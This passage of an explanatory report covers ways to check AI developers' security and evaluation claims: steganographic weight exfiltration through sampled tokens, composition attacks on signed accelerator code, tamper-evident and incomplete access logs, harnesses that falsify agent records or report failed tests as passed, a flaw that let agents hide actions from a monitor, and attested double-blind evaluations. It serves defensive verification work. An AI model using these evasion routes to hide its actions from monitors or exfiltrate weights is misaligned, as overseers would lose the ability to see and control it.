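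A language model chooses many of its tokens partly at random, so a compromised server could hide data in its answers by controlling some of those choices. The defence is to record the seed (the starting value for the random choices), rerun the request on a trusted machine and check whether it gives the same answer. Small differences between machines also cause occasional mismatches, so the checker needs a rule for how many are too many.

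*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) uses an e-process, a running score of the evidence that a server is not honest. The score starts at 1 and, if the server is honest, does not rise on average. The chance that an honest server ever reaches a score of 100 is at most 1 in 100, even if the checking continues for years. A developer can therefore check after every response without raising the chance of a false alarm above that limit.

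In tests on four models, the method quickly caught every simulated attacker who chose tokens without knowing the seed. Some attackers who knew the seed and hid only a few hundredths of a bit in each token went undetected for 250 responses. At 0.03 bits per token, an attacker would need about 130 trillion tokens to send even the 4-bit version of a trillion-parameter model. The checker would have far more than 250 responses by then, though the experiment doesn't show that this would be enough to catch the attacker. Sending a 256-bit key would take only about 8,500 tokens, which might fit in a few long answers, so the method is much more useful for protecting weights than for protecting the keys to them.

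### Signed code and what the chips cannot yet do

A program allowed to read the weights can also send them elsewhere. The SL5 draft therefore requires accelerators to check a signature on every piece of code before running it, including the small routines that perform individual calculations.

An assessor can examine who can sign code and what tests a program must pass before it is signed. Software can collect an attestation from each accelerator and compare the code it reports with the approved list. Authorised attackers can take control of a host computer and try to run an unsigned program. Their tests should include chips that passed the draft's acceptance test on delivery, because someone could have switched the feature off after that.

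Signed programs can be dangerous in combination. One approved routine might copy data from memory region A to region B, and another might send the contents of region B to the host. Both are harmless in normal use, but an attacker who controls the order in which they run could use them to extract the weights. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack. When they published their draft in March 2026, commercial accelerators could not prevent it.

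The drafters describe two possible remedies. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, has the accelerator check that tasks run in an approved order, and does not rely on the host's main processor for security. Alternatively, a developer could combine many small routines into a few large ones and verify that none of them leaks data, alone or with the others. This would require no changes from chipmakers, but could make the developer's software more complicated. The drafters don't yet know whether either remedy is practical for training and research.

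According to the SL5 draft, NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators rely on a protected area of the host's main processor to isolate their memory and verify their code. The draft requires the accelerator to control its own memory, so an assessor would have to record "other than satisfied" for a system built on Blackwell. Anthropic's paper on confidential inference, written with the security firm Pattern Labs, also distinguishes accelerators that have this protection built in from those that depend on a link to the main processor. For the second type, the assessor also has to test the processor and the link.

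Because commercial threat models leave out physical attacks, the developer must rely on locks, escorts and cameras to stop a technician who can open the server. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes stronger hardware protection for weights in places where today's protected processing areas are not secure enough, such as sensitive national security sites. Chipmakers need years to add such features, so a developer cannot fix the problem by changing settings.

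### Why nobody can prove that there is no other copy

Even a developer that passes every test can't prove that its inventory of model weights is complete. If the inventory lists 14 copies, all the hashes match, and a search of the developer's systems finds no others, a fifteenth copy could still exist. A search covers only the places that someone thought of and could reach, so it can miss a disk in somebody's drawer, and a competent thief will have taken the copy somewhere else. A search can still disprove the developer's claim by finding a single unlisted copy.

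An assessor can at least measure how well the search works by hiding, say, 30 decoy files in randomly chosen parts of the developer's systems and counting how many the search finds. If it misses a fraction *m* of such files, the chance that it finds all 30 is (1 − *m*)³⁰, which falls to 5% when *m* is about 9.5%. So if the search finds all 30, the assessor can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in ten. If it found all of 300 decoys, the figure would be about one in a hundred.

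These figures apply only to files like the decoys, in places where the assessor could put them. They are a reasonable guide to copies that a researcher forgot about, but they are of very little use for deliberately hidden copies and no use for copies that have left the company.

A developer can also make unlisted copies useless by decrypting the weights only on attested accelerators, so that every copy elsewhere is encrypted. A forgotten backup is then much less dangerous, and the assessor can concentrate on the few devices that handle the key. When the developer retires a model, it can destroy the key to disable all the encrypted copies at once, including forgotten ones.

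It is difficult to establish that the weights were protected from the beginning. Training produces them as plain numbers, so the protection has to cover the first training run and every checkpoint. An enclave built this year can't protect a checkpoint that an engineer copied to an ordinary server last year. An assessor should therefore ask when the protection started and treat earlier models separately.

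No one can prove that a second copy of the key doesn't exist. But if a chip generates its own key and has no function for revealing it, the claim that there is no copy depends mainly on how the chip was designed and made, and every buyer can rely on the same examination of the design. This argument isn't yet strong enough for SL5, mainly because of the gaps in current accelerators.

Until it is, a developer could make a narrower claim that an assessor can check, such as "On 1 June, we searched these systems by this method. We found 14 copies, all in the inventory, and the search also found 29 of the assessor's 30 decoys." This is less reassuring than "we know where every copy is", but a customer can see how much work the developer did and which systems it left out.

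### What outside assessors have published

No outside body appears to have published an assessment of Anthropic's or OpenAI's weight security in 2025 or 2026. The companies have disclosed some related work.

In May 2025, Anthropic reported that third parties had audited the initial design of its ASL-3 controls and made "important suggestions" for improving it. Anthropic didn't name the auditors or describe their suggestions. A design audit also can't establish whether the finished system follows the design. The company said it hires penetration testers, but the report doesn't include their results.

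Outside reviewers have since examined other parts of Anthropic's safety work. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the company's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. The Next Web noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not yet used its power to demand an outside review of such reports.

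OpenAI has published even less about its weights. In August 2026, it announced "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" among the stricter controls for its Astra model. On Huang and colleagues' scale, "encryption" could mean anything from an improvised arrangement to end-to-end protection with a hardware security module. OpenAI describes three forms of outside testing, which cover its models' abilities and safeguards and the methods for evaluating them, but do not include an audit of weight security.

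The closest OpenAI has come to such a check is a three-week pilot in July and August 2026, in which METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, each sent a researcher into the company to study the system that monitors its own AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. The pilot did not assess who holds the weights, but it showed that outsiders with inside access can find faults in a developer's controls within weeks.

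## Checking whether access logs are true and complete

A developer may know where every copy of its weights is and still not know who has read them. For that it relies on its access log. A developer that says "we log every access to the weights" is making three claims:

- Nobody has altered an entry since the software wrote it.
- Nobody has removed an entry.
- Every access produced an entry.

Cryptography can settle the first two almost completely but doesn't help with the third. A careful thief would attack the third, since leaving no entry is safer than having to delete one.

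Published controls offer little help in checking whether access logs are true and complete. FedRAMP's logging indicator calls for tamper-resistant logs but doesn't specify how to confirm that the logs are complete, and RAND's table of controls for model weights has no entry on access logs. Thiergart and colleagues left NIST's whole family of logging controls out of the first SL5 draft, though they note that SL5 will also need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines.

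### Chaining the entries together

The oldest protection against altered entries is a hash chain. The software computes a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the previous hash:

hash₃ = H(hash₂, entry 3)

H is the hash function. If someone changes entry 2, its hash and every later hash change. Deleting or reordering entries has the same effect. An assessor who wrote down the latest hash on Friday can recompute the chain on Monday and check whether it still produces that hash.

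*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports 500 trials of a chain that also uses a secret key. The testers edited, deleted, reordered or forged entries in short logs, and the check detected the tampering every time. But the attacker in those trials didn't have the key, whereas a developer under assessment usually runs its own log and holds the key.

Cloud providers offer a partial solution. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* describes how Amazon's activity-logging service creates and signs a file every hour. The file contains a hash of every log file from the past hour and the signature of the previous hourly file. The service signs with its own private key, so a customer can't forge these files. But the protection starts only when the service delivers a log file, and by default the signed files are kept with the logs in storage that the customer controls.

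### Merkle trees and their two proofs

A chain is slow to check because the assessor needs every link between the entry in question and the latest hash. For a log of 80 million events, that might mean 800 megabytes of data, according to Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*. Their alternative needs about 3 kilobytes. It uses a Merkle tree, in which the software hashes the entries, then hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, is left. A log of eight entries looks like this:

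```
                      root
                /              \
            h1234              h5678
           /     \            /     \
        h12      h34       h56      h78
       /  \     /  \      /  \     /  \
      h1  h2   h3  h4    h5  h6   h7  h8
```

Here h3 is the hash of entry 3, h34 is the hash of h3 and h4 together, and the root depends on all eight entries.

Suppose an assessor has the root and wants to confirm that entry 3, in which an engineer read the weights, is still in the log. The developer hands over entry 3 and three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. This is an inclusion proof. The assessor computes:

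1. h3 from entry 3
2. h34 = H(h3, h4)
3. h1234 = H(h12, h34)
4. root = H(h1234, h5678)

If the result matches the assessor's root, entry 3 is in the log, unchanged and in third place. Doubling the length of the log adds only one hash to the proof.

A consistency proof checks all the older entries at once. Suppose the assessor saved the root on Monday, when the log had six entries and the root was H(h1234, h56). By Friday the log has eight entries, and the developer supplies h1234, h56 and h78. The assessor hashes the first two together and checks that the result is Monday's root. Then the assessor hashes h56 with h78 to get h5678, and h1234 with h5678 to get Friday's root. Both calculations use h1234 and h56, which together cover the first six entries. If someone had deleted entry 2 on Wednesday, the left half of the tree would have changed, and nobody could in practice find hashes that produce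 both roots.

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), an experimental internet specification, defines both proofs. It uses one prefix when hashing an entry and another when hashing a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry. The logs hold the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers, and website owners can search them for certificates they didn't request. *Right to History* (2026) applies the same kind of log to the actions of AI agents.

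### Why the root has to leave the company

These proofs can't expose tampering if the developer holds the only copy of the earlier root. The developer could delete entry 2, rebuild the tree from the remaining entries and present a new root, and every proof from the new tree would pass. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an audit chain for AI agents, acknowledges that only an outside copy would expose such a rewrite by a privileged user. A root is typically 32 bytes and in practice reveals nothing about the entries, so a developer has no security reason to withhold it.

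The developer also has to send roots often. If it sends one only at midnight, an engineer who reads the weights at 10:05 and deletes the log entry at 10:20 won't be caught, because no outside root covered that entry. Sending a root every minute would leave the engineer less than a minute to delete the entry undetected.

A dishonest developer could also keep two logs and send the root of one to its regulator and the root of the other to its insurer. Both would receive proofs that pass. Laurie and colleagues warn that a log can mislead people this way. Crosby and Wallach suggest that the recipients exchange roots, or that the log's operator publish each root where everyone sees the same one. Somebody also has to ask for the proofs, because an operator who knows that nobody will check a particular root can tamper with the entries under it without being caught.

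### Why an intact log can be incomplete

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that no amount of signing or chaining can show that a log is complete. The argument, applied here to model weights, compares two possible histories. In the first, three engineers read the weights with permission, and the log has three entries. In the second, the same three reads take place, but a fourth person also reads the weights by a route that writes no entry. The log, its hashes, its signatures and every root held outside are identical in both histories. A test that uses only these must give the same result both times, so it can't confirm that the first log is complete without wrongly confirming the second.

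Disproving the claim is easier, because one well-documented access missing from the log is enough. Zhao therefore allows three verdicts: supported, contradicted and undecidable. NIST's "other than satisfied" combines the last two. Reporting them separately is useful for an access log, because a contradicted claim means that someone got in without being logged, while an undecidable one means that nobody kept the records needed to check.

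Some designers are open about this limit. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a tamper-evident log for AI agents, lists completeness as an explicit non-goal.

Entries also go missing without any dishonesty, and chaining them would not have helped in the following two cases. AWS's *Logging requests with server access logging* warns that Amazon's storage service delivers server access logs on a best-effort basis and that they are not meant to be a complete record of all requests. According to the AI Incident Database's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Allegedly Allowed File Access Without Audit Log Entry*, a researcher reported in 2025 that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, could open and summarise files without creating an audit entry. Microsoft reportedly fixed the flaw that August.

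### Comparing independent records

Financial auditors test whether a company's books are complete by taking documents that outsiders wrote and checking that the books record them. An assessor can test the access logs for model weights in the same way, because a real access usually leaves traces in several systems.

| Second record | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The storage provider's request counts and bills | Reads of the file that have no log entry | Reads of copies stored elsewhere |
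| Network traffic | Large transfers that no entry explains | Slow leaks, and disks that someone carries out |
| The key server | Decryptions that have no log entry | Later reads on a machine that has already decrypted the weights |
| Door entries | Visits to the server room with no matching maintenance job | Remote access, and people who follow a colleague in |

The assessor has to check that every key release has a matching log entry, because a release without one suggests that the log is incomplete. The assessor also has to look for log entries with no matching key release. These suggest false entries, which someone might have added to make a theft look like a routine job.

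Comparing totals can also expose gaps in a log. If the log records five complete reads of a 2-terabyte model in a week, but 12 terabytes left the storage servers, the developer needs to explain the other 2 terabytes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes similar accounting for data centres. An operator would declare how its chips had been used, and inspectors would check that the remaining chip-hours were too few for a secret training run.

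AWS customers already have a second record of this kind in their usage reports, which AWS says may include requests missing from the access log.

Agreement between records is good evidence only if no single person can change them all. If one administrator runs the access log, the key server and the badge system, that person can make all three agree. The cloud provider's records are better evidence because the developer's staff usually can't change them, though a suspect who works for the provider might be able to.

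### Accesses by AI agents

The best test of this method so far involves AI agents. An agent runs inside a program called a harness, which passes the model's requests to other software and records what happened. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework's own software.

The researchers then made one harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never produced. The harness's own hash chain passed its check all 28 times, because the records were already false when the harness computed the hashes. The researchers had also recorded the messages to and from the model, the processes that started and the files that changed in a ledger outside the harness. This ledger exposed the false records in all 28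 runs.

In a later test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. The check for added or changed text flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. Carefully reading a single record was less effective than comparing it with a second one. In an earlier test, the best AI reader noticed about half of the alterations. The ledger also revealed unplanned omissions. In 19 of 28 runs, SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejected some of the model's replies and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections.

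Dai and colleagues also tried a harness that reported a failed test as passed, both in the record and to the model. The false result therefore also appeared in the ledger's copy of the messages, and only the operating system's record of the test process exposed it. An assessor checking an agent's use of the weights should look at what happened in the storage system as well as at the agent's conversation.

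The comparison rules also need checking. Harnesses legitimately add some text, so the researchers had to exempt it. On one set of 115 clean records, the exemptions they had named beforehand left 37 records flagged. Further exemptions, some written after they had read the records, reduced this to 1. An assessor who adds exemptions this way may be removing false alarms or creating a place to hide an entry. Settling the list of exemptions before seeing the logs is safer.

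If a person and an agent share an account, an auditor may not be able to tell which of them acted. In an example that Zhao constructed, a mail server recorded four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's signed log has only three. A person might have sent the fourth, so the auditor can't attribute it to the agent. Each entry in a log of access to the weights should name the agent, the person it was working for, the file and the destination. An entry that reads only "copy" could describe a backup or a theft. Zhao points out that a draft internet standard for agents' identities requires logs to include the requested action but doesn't require details such as the recipient.

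### Planting known accesses

An assessor can also access the system and check whether the log records it. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) describes such a test by the monitoring company Datadog on Microsoft's tool for building agents. Datadog made changes that, according to Microsoft's documentation, would appear in the audit log, then waited 24 hours and searched for the entries. The log was missing four kinds of change, including removing an agent's login requirement and switching off the record of its conversations.

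Microsoft fixed the logging, and in October 2025 the testers confirmed that all four kinds appeared. By November, two were going missing again. Microsoft's engineers later said they couldn't reproduce the problem. A developer should therefore repeat the test regularly, and always after software updates.

For the weights, the assessor would use a decoy file stored under the same rules. If a fault affects every access of one kind, a single planted access of that kind reveals it. Detecting random losses takes more planted accesses, and the arithmetic is the same as for the decoys that test a search for unlisted copies. If the system fails to record 1% of accesses at random, 300 planted accesses have about a 95% chance of revealing it, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. For a loss rate of 0.1%, the same confidence takes about 3,000. Even if the system records all 300, the loss rate could still be just under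 1%, which would mean nearly 10,000 unrecorded accesses a year in a system with a million.

The assessor should try every known access route at least once. Suppose an emergency route carries 0.1% of accesses and never writes a log entry. If the assessor spreads 300 test accesses in proportion to normal traffic, there is a 26% chance that any of them will use that route, but the assessor would find the fault by deliberately trying the route once.

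The calculation assumes that a planted access is as likely to go missing from the log as any other, so it doesn't work against someone who hides only chosen accesses. If an administrator suppresses the entries for three of their own reads, all the planted entries remain, and the assessor could plant 300,000 accesses and find none of them missing.

A developer that recognises the planted accesses can make sure they are logged, so the assessor should disguise them. The assessor can use ordinary staff accounts at secret times, and give the developer a hash of the list beforehand to prove later that it wasn't made up afterwards. This doesn't help against thieves, who know which accesses are their own and can remove only those from the log. To catch them, the assessor needs a record that the thieves can't change, or a colleague who reports them. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower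 programmes to work for a wide range of claims, and an engineer may well know about an unlogged route that the assessor has never heard of.

### Querying a log without taking a copy

Access logs show when employees work and on which projects, and door entries show where they were. Logs of agents' actions may include customers' text, and the names of machines and accounts would be useful to an attacker. A developer therefore has good reasons not to hand over the whole log, and the assessor seldom needs it.

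The way the developer keeps its records can provide some of the protection. Zhao recommends that the second record hold only the fields needed to decide the claim, and that the developer limit who can see it and for how long. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of entries and lets the operator disclose them one event at a time. In *aiAuthZ*, an operator can permanently erase old personal content without breaking the chain, because the hashes cover the decision taken and a fingerprint of the content, both of which remain.

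Inclusion proofs also limit what an assessor sees. In the worked example, the assessor saw entry 3 and only hashes of the rest. However, an assessor can guess a short, predictable entry by hashing every employee's name with every second of the day and looking for a match. To prevent this, the software should add a secret random number to each entry before hashing it.

An inclusion proof doesn't stop a developer from leaving out entries. If an assessor asks for all accesses to the weights, the developer might produce entry 3 and omit entry 6. Crosby and Wallach solve this by adding flags to the tree. The software flags each entry that concerns the weights and every point above it in the tree, and includes the flags in the hashes. If entries 3 and 6 are flagged, the developer returns them with the hashes h4, h5, h12 and h78 and their flags. The assessor recomputes the root and confirms that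 none of those four branches is flagged. This shows that entries 3 and 6 are the only flagged entries, without the assessor having to read any others.

Other labels work the same way. If each point in the tree also stores the size of the largest transfer below it, an assessor can request every transfer above 1 gigabyte. The developer has to choose the labels when it creates the log. The method also relies on the software labelling each entry correctly, so an assessor should read a random sample of unflagged entries as well.

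If a log has no such labels, the assessor can bring a program to the company. The program would run on a machine inside the company, recompute the root from all the log entries, compare it with the copy held outside, and run queries that both sides had agreed on. One query might list every key release with no log entry within five minutes. Only the results would leave the company, and most could be counts. The assessor would need names for the few mismatches, because explaining a key release means asking the person whose account requested it.

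## Checking that evaluations ran as reported

A complete access log can show that a testing program read the weights at 10:05, but not which questions the test included or whether the developer published the result of that run or a better one from the next day. If a developer reports that its new model gave harmful answers to 3% of dangerous requests, it is making five assertions, and each can be false even if nobody has altered a number.

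| Assertion | How it can be false although the 3% is correct |
|---|---|
| We tested this model | The developer tested a version with an extra filter in front of it |
| We used this test | Staff dropped the questions they found unclear, or the model had seen the questions in training |
| We used these settings | The testers tried each request once, but the report describes ten attempts |
| We disclosed every run | The 3% is the best of several runs |
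| We released the same model | Engineers compressed the model or trained it further after the test |

Undisclosed runs can greatly distort reported results. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research on a leading developer that tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking site, and published the top scorer. Picking the best of many runs also works with a single model. If its true failure rate is 5% and the developer tests it 27 times, on 200 fresh requests each time, the best run will typically show a failure rate of about 2%.

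*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a template for evaluation reports in which developers state whether they left out any runs and whether the tested version differs from the released one. Outsiders need evidence to check these statements.

### Hashes and signed run records

The easiest evidence to produce is a commitment made before the test. The developer writes down its plan, adds a secret random number and publishes a hash of the two together. If the developer later changes the plan, the hash will no longer match. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes such a system for benchmark scores, with a blockchain as the public record.

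The plan has to cover every choice that could improve the result. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) describes a protocol for auditing AI research agents in which registration fixes the model, task, tools, budgets, statistical analysis, and rules for selecting results and stopping. Every audit also uses up part of a fixed error budget once it starts, even if it never finishes. For example, a developer allowed a 5% chance of passing by luck could divide it among five runs at 1% each.

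A developer could still register 27 plans under 27 hashes and reveal only the one that worked. The registry therefore has to show how many plans each developer has registered and what happened to each one. It can't show trial runs that nobody registered, so an assessor would have to look for those in the records of computer use, much as they would look for unlogged reads of the weights.

After the test, the software can write a run record containing hashes of the weights, the questions, the grading code and the answers, along with the settings, the times and the result. A digital signature then protects the record from later changes. Few evaluation tools do this yet. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the three vendors it examined signs evaluation results cryptographically. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), a proposed standard for testing AI agents, says its current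 release produces unsigned files, which anyone handling them could edit. Planned improvements include hashes, signatures and a way to seal the expected answers so that the developer can't read them.

A signed record can still be false, because the developer's software could test one model and record the hash of another. The hash of the weights also covers only part of the system people use. Anthropic's classifiers were off on its contractor platforms for almost a year, and a hash of the weights would not have revealed this. The record should also identify the filters, the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) and the other software around the model.

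### Hardware attestation, from chip to result

To trust the hashes in a run record, an outsider needs evidence about the program that computed them, which a trusted execution environment (TEE) can provide. A TEE is a protected area of a computer where the hardware encrypts the memory, so even the computer's owner should be unable to read or change what happens inside. Engineers often call a TEE an enclave, but it is much smaller than the weight enclaves in the SL5 draft, which are groups of machines.

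Trask and colleagues and Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe similar procedures for running a test in a TEE:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip, which derives a private key from them. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the protected environment starts, each layer of software hashes the next layer before handing over control, from the firmware up to the testing program. These hashes are called measurements.
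3. The environment creates a fresh pair of encryption keys. The chip signs a report containing the measurements, the new public key and a random number from whoever requested the report. The random number stops anyone from passing off an old report as new.
4. The developer and the evaluator each check the chip's signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compare the measurements with the values they expect.
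5. The developer encrypts the weights with the help of the new public key, and the evaluator does the same with the questions and grading code. Only the environment they have just checked can decrypt them.
6. The environment hashes everything it has received, runs the test and publishes the result with those hashes in a signed statement.

In step 4, both parties need to know what the measurements should be. They usually get this from a reproducible build, where anyone who compiles the public source code gets exactly the same file and therefore the same hash. Without one, the parties can tell that the software hasn't changed but not what it does.

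The procedure can also connect the test to the released model. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the model that serves customers also runs in a TEE. The TEE does not start if the hash of the weights differs from the one in the test result, and each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the tested model. Hashing a large model for every answer would be slow, so *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the weights once at startup and reuses the value. Customers get this assurance only if the developer serves them from a machine with a TEE set up this way.

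### What attestation costs

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no access to graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run language models. They tested Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The protected version cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without protection and $0.12 on a GPU. Protected runs therefore cost about 48 times as much as runs on a GPU. The paper's summary gives this figure as 21.7, which is the ratio for the unprotected processors.

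Newer GPUs do this with much less overhead. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured the overhead on an NVIDIA H100, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured it on the H100's successor, the B200.

| Measured by | Model | Hardware | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | One H100 | 15% with one request at a time, 3% with 64 |
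| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | Four B200s | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | The same | Eight B200s | About 3% |

Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, found performance losses of 30 to 40% when the software was badly configured. They used a single machine, assumed it was secure and didn't time the attestation. The largest models need many machines, and Trask and colleagues list testing on more than one machine as future work. Even so, speed is no longer a good reason for a developer to refuse an attested test of a model that fits on one machine. In Trask and colleagues' experience, the main delays now come from legal agreements and code review.

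Schnabl and colleagues' prototype also shows how a hardware limit can undermine a claim about a model. They had to compress Llama to 4 bits per parameter to fit it in memory, which lowered its score on a general knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%. Their protocol can certify that the compressed model came from the original, and they treat its score as a valid approximation of the original's. The 7.5-point gap is a reason to doubt that, especially in a test for dangerous abilities, where a weaker model looks safer.

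### Where attestation can fail

If the manufacturer's certification keys leaked, someone could forge attestations from machines that don't exist. An evaluator could repeat the test on chips from several manufacturers, so readers could choose which attestation to trust. But as Schnabl and colleagues point out, this puts the model weights and test questions at greater risk, because a single broken TEE can leak them.

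Researchers have also published attacks on several kinds of TEE, including some that require physical access to the machine. Physical attacks matter more here than in ordinary cloud computing, because the developer has a motive to change the result and may own the data centre. An assessor can reject reports from chips with outdated firmware and insist on a data centre that the developer doesn't control. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

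Attestation covers one run at a time, so a developer could still run 27 attested tests and publish only one. Publishing every result automatically would help, but the party hosting the test can switch off the machine before the test finishes, which is the only special power the host has in Trask and colleagues' design. The environment should register each run publicly before it loads the questions, so that even abandoned runs are on record.

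The attested software can also contain a mistake. When Claude models reached the internet from a misconfigured test environment, an attestation of that environment would have given the correct hash, and anyone expecting that hash would have accepted it.

### Hiding the weights from one side and the questions from the other

An evaluator who sends questions through a developer's ordinary service reveals them to the developer, which might later train on them, perhaps by accident. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of the 31 models it examined. The evaluator could avoid revealing the questions by running the model on its own machines, but developers rarely hand over their weights. Mutual secrecy keeps the weights hidden from the evaluator and the questions hidden from the developer.

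A TEE makes this possible because both sides can send their secrets to a machine that neither can look inside. OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, first tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute in 2024, but only with an old public model, GPT-2, and five rows of a public biology dataset.

In August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the first test with real secrets in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Two evaluators tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one H100 in Google's cloud. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, used questions that the industry group MLCommons had kept in reserve and no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private questions about harmful content. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class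 AI model*, Google DeepMind could see neither the questions nor the answers, and neither evaluator could see the weights.

The code is harder to keep secret than the data. Google's program for running the model could copy the questions out of the protected environment, so AVERI would want to read it first. But the program contains trade secrets. Trask and colleagues solve this by letting each side black out parts of its code. The environment then confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.

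The pilot didn't fully achieve this. Rewriting Gemini to use only open-source functions would have taken too much work, so nobody could inspect or restrict all of Google's code. AVERI knowingly accepted this limitation. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the operating system's builds, because each build needs private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, disclose all three gaps. Isaac and colleagues state without qualification that Google can't see the evaluator's prompts. But to be sure of that, AVERI still had to partly trust Google, which supplied the model, the cloud and the verification service. The pilot is better evidence that two organisations will agree to such a test than that the test would stop a dishonest developer.

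A trusted third party could do the same job with less new technology. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a program that began in July 2026, in which NIST tests models on hidden datasets in an isolated environment. It starts with vision-language models, which handle images and text, and tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Developers and data owners have to trust NIST, which may be harder for a Chinese company than for an American one.

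### FlexHEG

Rival governments may want to check each other's models without trusting the same inspector or chipmaker. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware for this, called FlexHEG. It would put each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could encrypt them and sign statements about them. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its keys. The design would be open source so that every government could inspect it.

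To keep the model and the test secret from each other's owners, the developer would load encrypted weights and the evaluator would load encrypted questions. The guarantee processor would confirm that the chip ran the agreed test and release only a signed score. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that the devices could require tests during training and stop training if a model's abilities exceeded a limit.

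Today's TEEs already do part of this. The main additions would be an enclosure meant to withstand attacks by states and a processor whose workings can be verified. Both were still proposals in April 2025, when Petrie and colleagues expected that early versions might have to compromise on security. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips.

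### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation on secret data was correct without revealing the data. It relies on mathematics, so the evaluator doesn't have to trust a chipmaker or worry about who can open the server. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) applied such proofs to evaluations in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*.

The software translates the model into a long list of equations, which all hold only if someone has done the calculation correctly. It then uses these equations to produce a proving key for the developer and a short verification key for everyone else. The developer runs the model on each question as usual, then computes a proof that weights with a given hash turn that question into that answer. A further proof can combine the answers into a score without revealing the individual answers.

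A customer who later doubts which model is in use can send an answer back to the developer and demand a proof with the same hash, which the developer can't produce if it has switched models. If customers choose at random which answers to challenge, the developer has to prove only a few of them, but any answer from a different model could expose the switch.

The difficulty is the cost, which grows roughly in line with the number of operations in the model. South and colleagues measured it for one output from each of several small models:

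| Model | Parameters | Time to compute the proof | Size of the proving key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 3,600 | 0.3 seconds | 14 megabytes |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 390 megabytes |
| Small language model (nanoGPT) | 250,000 | 46 minutes | 219 gigabytes |

Checking the proof for one output of the language model, a single token, took less than three seconds, so the developer does almost all the work.

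Later systems are far more efficient. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM needed 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters. For 13 billion parameters, *DiFR* (2025) gives 803 seconds per token, or about 18 days for an answer of 2,000 tokens. A test with 200 such answers would take one machine about ten years. The developer already knows the answers, so it could work on many tokens at once, but the total amount of computing would be the same. Researchers are still trying to make proofs more efficient, for example by proving one layer of the model at a time, as in *NanoZK* (2026).

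*Towards Verifiable AI* also proposes a spot check that needs much less computation. The developer commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation with a Merkle tree, which takes about 6 milliseconds, and then reveals the values along one path through the network. The checker can verify them in about 12 milliseconds. But one path covers only a small part of the calculation, and the developer has to reveal the weights along it. A developer that wants to keep its weights secret would have to limit how many of these checks it allows.

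For now, a bank could use a full zero-knowledge proof to show how accurate a small credit-scoring model is. For a leading language model, a trusted execution environment (TEE) provides weaker assurance than a proof would, but at a price a developer might be willing to pay.

### Running the test again

A second team can also repeat the test. This needs no special hardware, and if the team writes its own software, it can find mistakes in the original. The result will differ somewhat by chance, so the assessor has to decide beforehand how large a difference matters.

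Suppose the assessor checks the reported 3% failure rate on 200 randomly chosen requests. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.024,

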